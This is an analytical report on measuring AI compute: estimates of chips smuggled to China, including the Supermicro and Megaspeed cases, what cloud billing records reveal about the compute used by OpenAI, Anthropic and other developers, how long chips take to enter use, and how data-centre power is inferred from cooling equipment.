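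Analysts can narrow the data by price and route. A shipment of servers at $300,000 each is much more likely to contain AI chips than one at $5,000 each. But even a large change in trade can be hard to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose sharply in early 2025. One observer suggested that either buyers were rushing to beat American export rules due in May, or Malaysian companies were processing the goods before sending them elsewhere.

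Counting every import would count many chips twice. Suppose 1,000 GPUs go from Taiwan to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers and ships them to Texas. Mexico and the United States each record an import, so adding their imports gives 2,000 GPUs. Analysts can correct this by subtracting each country's exports, which leaves no chips in Mexico and 1,000 in the United States. But customs records often give only a shipment's value. If the GPUs enter Mexico at $30 million and leave inside servers worth $36 million, Mexico's net imports are minus $6 million. Analysts therefore have to estimate the number of chips separately for parts and finished servers, using a different price per chip for each. Taiwan is harder to account for because it makes most of the chips and also assembles many servers, so a processor could leave Taiwan, return on a circuit board and leave again in a finished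 machine.

Both the exporting and the importing country should record each shipment, so one country's trade records can be checked against the other's. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal within China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters elsewhere do.

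The missing $3.2 billion would be about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 per Hopper chip, or about 210,000 if most of the chips were newer Blackwells. But the discrepancy doesn't prove smuggling. Malaysia may not count goods that only pass through its ports as exports, while China may still list them as coming from Malaysia. Some of the servers could also be ordinary ones without AI chips.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers took to China

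The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A chip diverted there remains in the sales total, but under the wrong buyer or country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate doesn't include chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent.

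An error of 660,000 H100e is only about 3 percent of the world total, but it matters a great deal for estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI's median would be about a third of the country's AI compute, and the top of its range would be more than half, so an analyst who relied on declared sales could understate China's compute by a factor of two.

Epoch AI's first method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains. They come to about 280,000 H100e. Some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI discounts that total. It then scales up the result to account for smuggling that nobody detected:

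smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The detection rate has the largest effect on the result. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent. It gives the 90 percent interval as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but as 10 to 60 percent in a note. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
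|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

The middle row is close to Epoch AI's own median for this method, 530,000 H100e.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI bases its assumed rate on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments. The assumed rate could easily be wrong, since chips are physical goods and smugglers may behave differently from tax evaders.

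The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged compute. Another large indictment could raise the estimate considerably, while an innocent explanation for Megaspeed's missing chips would lower it.

The second method estimates how many smuggled chips dealers sell within China. Reporters from two American newspapers each found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, although they spoke to only some of them. For that year, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers and annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Multiplying the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through these dealers, which would raise the total to about 146,000.

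This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is even wider than the first method's because the number of sellers and their sales are both very uncertain. If both are high, the total is very large.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the final range, but it may be too narrow because both methods use some of the same cases and press reports, and a mistake in one of those could affect both. Epoch AI also writes that it is "almost certain" the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, which is hard to reconcile with an interval that starts at 290,000 and leaves about a 5 percent chance of a lower figure.

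Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, extended their estimate through 2025.

| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
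| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly figures don't add up exactly to the totals because all are medians. Epoch AI's chip count is only 23 percent higher than the earlier one, but its compute total is 47 percent higher because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the powerful Blackwell chips. The similarity of the estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because Zakaria built on Grunewald and Fist's work and Epoch AI borrowed their way of estimating resale.

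Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's compute is located in China, but that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent. Smuggling may help explain the gap, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to 8 or 9 percent. The two datasets also cover different periods.

China's legal chip purchases have become harder to estimate from past sales because American policy keeps changing. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* describes licensing data showing that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is almost twice Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled in the previous two years. A licence only permits a sale, so some of the approved chips may never have shipped.

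### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. They allege the defendants arranged $2.5 billion of sales to an intermediary, which then sent servers to China. Supermicro's sales records would have shown that intermediary as the buyer.

The value of the servers that reached China is uncertain. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that arrived in April and May 2025, or about 29,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion. But prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the defendants arranged to sell went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did. The full $2.5 billion would be about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

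These remain allegations, and Epoch AI says courts have not yet ruled on many of the cases it counts. They also became public late. The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the unnamed buyer long before prosecutors published the indictment, so an outsider would not have known about the case for much of that time.

A smaller case in Singapore gives some support to another Epoch AI figure, the roughly 10,000 H100s it attributes to a company called Aperia. Singapore prosecutors say that two other companies bought 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight GPUs per server, that would be about 7,300 GPUs. The charges don't establish how many reached China.

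### Megaspeed's missing GPUs

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia GPUs and rents them out from data centres in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware since 2023, including at least 136,000 GPUs. The GPU count came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator. These figures work out to about $34,000 per GPU, which is plausible for a mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips.

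Nvidia had catalogued only enough Megaspeed equipment at the company's sites to hold about 86,000 GPUs. The accounting relation for the installed base shows what could explain the difference:

136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 retired, waiting, diverted or miscounted

Retirement can't explain much of the gap between Megaspeed's recorded imports and Nvidia's count, because the company had been importing for less than three years. Some GPUs could have been in storage, and others could have arrived after Nvidia's count. Customs officials might also have recorded the same machines twice if Megaspeed moved them between Malaysia and Indonesia. Some GPUs may have been diverted, but the numbers alone aren't enough to establish whether that happened.

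The Blackwell chips make storage or late arrival a less convincing explanation for the gap. At least 68,000 of the imported GPUs, more than half, were Blackwells, and most had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report. Yet Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand on their visits. That would leave more than 60,000 Blackwells unaccounted for, more than the total gap of 50,000. The catalogue and the visits probably covered different dates or sites, so analysts can't treat them as a single inventory.

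Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of the 50,000 missing GPUs were Blackwells, which makes all 50,000 equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Its model also includes the possibility that none of them reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, gives the same $4.6 billion import figure, but it relies on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

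Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. In November 2026, the company hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export rules.

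Megaspeed nonetheless received another batch of Blackwells in late 2025, according to the summary of Bloomberg's report. It reportedly also bought from the server maker Aivres, so those chips may have left Nvidia before the cut-off. A regulator that collected records only from chip designers could miss later sales by server makers.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). American exports to them now need licences, which the department will probably refuse. The official rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but contains no claim that any occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

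The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation but disclosed no charges when it described the case in mid-November. Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary exported any of its hardware, although Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says there is no evidence that any left the country. Singapore is also still investigating, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

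The law firm's census could settle much of the dispute if it records serial numbers that Nvidia can match to its shipments. A total without serial numbers would be less convincing, because it wouldn't show whether the GPUs were the ones Megaspeed imported. Megaspeed hasn't disclosed how many GPUs it owns or which models they are.

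## Can cloud sales show who is using the chips?

Cloud firms know which companies rent their chips and for how long, so their records could account for most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They would reveal much less about Google and Meta, which run their own models largely on their own chips. Outsiders can't see these records, so they have to estimate each developer's compute from its electricity supply or spending. The two methods gave nearly the same estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, but quite different estimates for Anthropic.

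### Renters and owners

OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. Anthropic rented mostly from Amazon and Google until 2025 and has since added several more suppliers.

Google and Meta divide their chips among many businesses. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The rest serves search, advertising and other products as well as its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

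SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), rents chips to Anthropic, a direct rival. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Neither ownership records nor satellite images would show this change in who uses the chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

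| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
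| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centres |

The figures measure available capacity, including any chips that were idle. The intervals are widest for the labs inside Google and Meta, where analysts have to guess how the parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI can't tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, but is almost certain that Anthropic had less than OpenAI. The dataset doesn't yet include Chinese developers.

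### Two estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into compute by estimating how many chips the power could run:

H100e = power for computing equipment (MW) × H100e per MW

The first step is to adjust the disclosed figure. OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true number could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. Epoch AI also sees a 10 percent chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the chips. After these and other adjustments, the median estimate is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90 percent interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

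The second step depends on which chips OpenAI has. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. The 1,950 megawatts would therefore provide 1.34 million H100e if OpenAI had only H100s, or 2.36 million if it had only GB200s.

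OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier. That gives about 890 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.74 million H100e. Chip sales data therefore help even here, by indicating which kinds of chips the electricity was probably powering.

The other method starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025:

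H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

A yearly total understates the spending rate in December if spending grew during the year. If spending grew smoothly between the two totals, OpenAI would have been spending about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At that rate, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.64 million H100e implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. The estimate's 90 percent interval is 1.14 to 2.41 million, wider than that of the power-based estimate, because it depends on assumptions about both price and the pattern of growth.

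| Date | From power (H100e) | From spending (H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | Spending estimate 32% higher |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | Spending estimate 6% lower |

The close match for 2025 is good evidence that the total is about right, since one method starts from power and the other from spending. But the gap for 2024 suggests that the match is partly luck. Smooth growth would put OpenAI's spending rate at about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024. At that rate, OpenAI would have paid about $3 per H100e-hour for 384,000 H100e, compared with the $2.30 implied by the spending estimate. Alternatively, its spending may have risen later than the smooth curve assumes. Rounding also matters more for 2024, because a 50-megawatt rounding error is 8 percent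 of the 0.6 gigawatts OpenAI disclosed for that year but less than 3 percent of the 1.9 gigawatts for 2025.

Both methods probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent. Whether to count them depends on the purpose. OpenAI can't switch them to training, so a regulator interested in the company's capacity for large training runs could reasonably leave them out.

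### Power and spending disagree for Anthropic

The best power figure for Anthropic comes from its competitor OpenAI, which estimated in an investor memo that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. OpenAI used the memo to argue that it was well ahead in compute, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

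Anthropic also uses a wider range of chips. Amazon's Trainium2 probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's power and provides only about 750 H100e per megawatt, while Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs provide about 980. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives the estimate of 1.19 million H100e.

Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than its power capacity does. Its power capacity was about 74 percent of OpenAI's, but its reported cloud bill for 2025, also $6.8 billion, was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. If its spending grew smoothly from $2.5 billion in 2024, it would have reached a rate of about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. At OpenAI's implied price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 720,000 H100e, roughly 40 percent less than the power estimate.

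Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, its chips may be cheaper, or the two companies' figures may cover different costs. Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, supports the first explanation. Its compute and infrastructure bill was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The total for the year was $7.3 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That leaves about $5 billion for the second half, more than twice the first-half figure.

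The prospectus also helps estimate Anthropic's spending rate at the end of 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The first quarter therefore cost about $3.4 billion. Since spending was rising, the yearly rate at the end of 2025 was probably between $10 billion and $13.4 billion. If the figure of 1.19 million H100e is right, Anthropic was paying about $0.95 to $1.30 per H100e-hour.

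That is 25 to 45 percent less than the price implied for OpenAI, but it is plausible for a company that relies heavily on Trainium and TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPU v7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, although cloud customers may not receive the whole saving.

Amazon's two data centres for Anthropic provide a lower limit on Anthropic's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the Indiana site held 470,000 H100e and the Mississippi site, which may also serve other customers, held 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs. A total well below 700,000 H100e is therefore implausible, but data on the two sites alone can't show whether the true figure is 900,000 or 1.5 million.

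The growth of Anthropic's compute is even less certain than its size. Epoch AI has no power figure for the end of 2024, so it uses spending to estimate 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The 2025 median is nearly six times that estimate, but some of the increase could come from the change in method.

### How much of the world's compute the five developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the five developers together were probably using less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 20 to 30 percent, and the labs at Google and Meta for about 15 percent.

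The September estimates support that conclusion, though not by a wide margin if chips take a long time to install. The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers' share was 38 percent. If the lag is two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51 percent. But a longer lag would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta, and correcting for that lowers the share to about 47 percent.

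The rest of the compute goes to smaller language-model developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, robotics, biology and many other uses. A regulator that assumed every chip served a leading AI lab would overestimate those labs' capacity by a factor of two or more.

The leading developers' share has probably risen since then. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Higher prices account for some of the increase, since GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent by May. If the two companies keep growing faster than the industry, a few customers' bills will cover a larger and larger share of the world's AI compute.

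### What a cloud firm can see

A cloud firm has to know whom to bill, and which chips it has set aside for each customer and for how long. It also operates the building, so it can measure electricity use and network traffic.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Account and contract | The legal entity that pays | Its owners, or the final user if it resells |
| Chip-hours by chip model | The capacity the customer reserved or used | What the chips were doing |
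| Cluster layout | The most chips the customer could link for one job | Whether it linked them |
| Power use | When the chips were busy | Which model or task kept them busy |
| Network traffic | Whether chips mostly exchanged data with each other or with outside users | The content of the data |

Chip-hours are much better evidence of compute use than dollars, because prices vary so much. Since October 2026, Google has had a contract to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes they are Blackwells, which would make them about 280,000 H100e and the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. An analyst who assumed OpenAI's implied 2025 price of $1.70 would infer about 740,000 H100e from the same bill, more than two and a half times Epoch's figure. A record of chip-hours by chip model would avoid this error.

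Even chip-hours can overstate use if they come from contracts. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Power readings would show whether the chips were running.

Power use and network traffic can also suggest whether a cluster is being used for training or inference. In a large training job, thousands of chips repeatedly compute and then exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together and most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. Inference usually rises and falls with customers' requests over the day and sends more data in and out of the building. These are only tendencies, and a customer could run both kinds of work on the same cluster.

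A cloud firm normally doesn't look at the training data, code or model parameters on the chips it rents out. Customers can encrypt stored data and network traffic, and contracts and privacy law usually limit what the firm may inspect. A firm that rents out whole machines may not control any of the software on them.

The main exception is when a cloud firm runs the model itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, so they know that the chips running those models for customers are doing inference. This inference probably accounted for only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's rough calculation.

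Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs and use this to compete with it, Forlini reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also compete with it. AI developers would therefore have commercial reasons to resist any rule requiring their cloud suppliers to monitor them more closely.

### Resellers, split purchases and subsidiaries

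A cloud firm may not know who is using its chips if its customer is another cloud firm. In CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, two unnamed customers brought in 45 and 20 percent of revenue. Epoch AI says they are almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. If Microsoft rented some of that capacity to its own customers, CoreWeave's records would list only Microsoft, and a regulator adding up both companies' sales would count the same chip-hours twice.

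Anonymous figures can still set useful limits. CoreWeave's revenue was about $2 billion that quarter, and no other customer made up more than 10 percent of it. Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, therefore spent no more than about $200 million. Annualized, that is at most about a third of the contract's eventual yearly rate, so the full capacity can't have been running yet.

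Chip designers can sometimes identify a large user even when it buys only through cloud firms. Nvidia told investors that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one "AI research and deployment company" buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself with the same phrase. Nvidia didn't give the amount.

Customers that split their purchases among cloud firms pose the same problem as pharmacies that bought opioids from several distributors. A regulator would need matching records from every supplier to see everything a customer bought. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, names at least eight suppliers. Tom's Hardware adds the deals up to roughly $800 billion over the next decade, and the largest item, about $161 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, is only a fifth of that. Anthropic treats all its compute as one shared resource and has built software to assign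 work to different chips at different cloud firms.

Published accounts can't replace those records. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Google's and Amazon's filings include their very large Anthropic contracts only within broader totals, while SpaceX's prospectus gives the terms of its smaller one.

The form of a contract could affect what a regulator learns, as the Broadcom leases show. Anthropic plans to get a growing share of its compute by leasing hardware and having partners run the data centres, partly to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It wouldn't be buying those chips and might not be buying a cloud service either, so a reporting rule that covered only chip sales and cloud services could miss one of the world's largest AI fleets.

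Foreign subsidiaries create another gap. A contract names a legal entity, which might be a new company in Singapore with a parent in another country. If three subsidiaries of one developer each rent 10,000 chips, the cloud firm may record three medium-sized customers instead of one large one. Counting them as one customer requires reliable ownership information, which customer-identification rules are partly meant to provide.

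### Companies that use their own chips

When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, no cloud bill needs to exist, so outsiders have to estimate how much of its compute goes to DeepMind. Epoch AI starts with about 3.4 million H100e in working chips and divides them equally between Google's cloud business and everything else:

DeepMind's share = (0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

The 35 percent is the share of the cloud half assumed to go to DeepMind, mainly for business customers using its Gemini models. The 57 percent is DeepMind's assumed share of the other half. Both figures are largely guesses, with ranges of 20 to 61 percent and 40 to 81 percent, respectively.

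Other evidence hasn't settled the matter. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40 percent of Google's compute. If that is right and half goes to the cloud business, only 10 percent would be left for consumer chatbots, advertising, search and everything else, which seems too little. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of spending in 2025 in a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. But the category also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Alphabet doesn't say how much of the total it spent on compute.

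Meta is similar. Analysts guessed in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 percent of its GPUs ran recommendation systems, but the company has since moved towards frontier AI and doesn't publish the split. Microsoft and Amazon may also have large internal AI projects, but Epoch AI says it knows little about their scale. To measure internal use at any of these companies, a regulator would need the company's internal records of which teams used the chips.

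## How much of the compute sold is running, and how much of it trains models?

At the end of 2025, probably 60 to 80 percent of all the AI compute ever sold was running. Final training runs at the five leading developers used perhaps 2 percent of the compute sold. The first estimate depends mainly on how long chips take to install, and the second on how companies divide their compute among tasks. Few companies disclose this division, and none disclose it in full.

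### Chips waiting to start work

Epoch AI uses the total compute sold by an earlier date to estimate how much is running now. Companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running at that point if chips take one quarter to enter use, or about 12 million if they take two.

The amount of idle compute grows with sales. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies sold about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. A one-quarter lag between sale and use would have left that compute idle in September, almost half as much as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

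Part of the lag comes from accounting, because Nvidia may record a sale when chips reach a server maker, before a cloud firm receives them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. These figures leave out the time chips spend with server makers, because CoreWeave counts from when it receives the hardware.

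Some delays affect the whole industry at once. Many cloud firms reportedly received GB200 racks in early 2025 but couldn't use them for months because they overheated. New data centres may also have to wait for power. Epoch AI argues that a lasting shortage of power would eventually reduce chip sales, because companies wouldn't keep buying chips they couldn't switch on. That is reasonable over several years, but buyers may stockpile chips for a while to secure future supply, and an analyst might not find out until sales fell.

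Contracts are an even worse guide to working capacity than deliveries. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so a signed deal may cover chips that don't exist yet.

Applying a single typical lag to every chip can also be misleading if some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips spend a year in storage and the rest start running immediately. Companies had sold about 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024, a third of the total sold by the end of 2025. A one-year lag for every chip would therefore imply that only those 6.7 million were running at the end of 2025. In the example, the true figure would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips sold during 2025 would also be running.

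The same lag leaves a larger share of chips idle at a company that is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of Google's compute and 74 percent of Meta's was running at the end of 2025. It assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters for both, but Google's compute grew about 3.7-fold that year and Meta's 2.8-fold.

For Amazon and Huawei, Epoch AI isn't sure whether its figures describe chips sold or chips already deployed. If they describe deployed chips, subtracting a lag would wrongly remove some chips that were already running.

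### Old and broken chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired or broken chips from its sales totals, but this has had little effect so far because most AI chips are new. Nvidia's compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, when its main AI chip was the A100. An A100 cost about $10,000 to $15,000 and had roughly a third of an H100's rated speed. If all that revenue had come from A100s, they would amount to 240,000 to 360,000 H100e. Even if their owners had scrapped every one by the end of 2025, the world total would be less than 2 percent too high.

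Chip retirement will matter more if sales level off, because in 2028 the 10 million or more H100e sold in 2025 will turn three years old, the low end of a chip's typical lifespan.

Breakdowns can also make a sales total higher than the number of working chips. When a chip fails and its owner buys another, the total includes two chips, but only one works. A free replacement under warranty brings in no revenue, so a revenue-based estimate would correctly count one chip.

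Chips can drop out of frontier training before they stop working. Epoch AI measures how long each chip design remains in use for frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when published. Once a design is no longer used for these models, owners can still use the chips to serve customers, so the chips remain part of the installed base.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

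An analyst can also estimate working capacity by examining data centres. Epoch AI finds large sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Owners normally need air-quality permits for diesel generators. The permit applications often give the generators' number and capacity, and sometimes include blueprints.

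Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI uses this relation:

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of cooling products.

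One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute provide one ton of cooling, or 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

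The two results differ by less than 1 percent. For a company like Google, the overhead factor should be between 1 and 1.2, so the building can supply roughly 175 to 210 megawatts to its computers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives a higher figure of 237 megawatts for the whole site, presumably because that includes other buildings.

The next step is to convert power into compute. Epoch AI believes the Omaha site uses four versions of Google's TPU, from the v5e to the v7, and estimates that they provide 199,000 H100e, or 840 per megawatt. At the average rate for Google's whole fleet, about 1,009 per megawatt, the site would have 239,000 H100e, so a wrong guess about the chips could cause a larger error than the cooling model did.

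The choice of chips will matter even more as Google replaces old ones. Epoch AI expects the site's power to rise by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, but its compute to rise 4.5-fold. A utility's electricity supply records would show only the increase in power.

### How far to trust the data-centre estimates

Omaha is one of only two sites where Epoch AI has been able to check its model against a known cooling capacity, and both estimates were almost exact. When it compared the model with less direct evidence, such as the number of chips at a site, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. That range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80 percent of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

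Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which implied an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for the building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps in estimating a data centre's power capacity. Epoch AI has six estimates for Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that OpenAI uses, based on evidence such as cooling equipment, chips and direct reports of power capacity. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, including cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

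Images are less useful for establishing exactly when chips start running. The second group of chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 amounts to 278,000 H100e, half the compute known to be running at Colossus 1 and 2 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that some of that group was running by then. It sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a site is operating, but it has to obtain them site by site.

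The data-centre estimates are only partly independent of chip sales. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from its estimates of what the owner bought one quarter earlier. It tries to avoid circular reasoning by using only the ownership estimates that don't depend on data-centre research. But because this method assumes a one-quarter lag, the data-centre estimates can be used to measure the lag only at sites where the chips are known from other evidence.

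Incomplete coverage is a bigger limitation. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It based the world total on chip sales. The database may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. It therefore can't yet show whether 12 million or 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. It is more useful for checking what a particular company has installed at a large site.

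Others would also find it hard to reproduce the estimates exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its model to companies rather than publishing it.

### How developers divide their compute

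AI developers use the chips they run to serve customers and to do research and development (R&D). R&D includes final training runs, small experiments, generating data for later training, and training models that the developer never releases.

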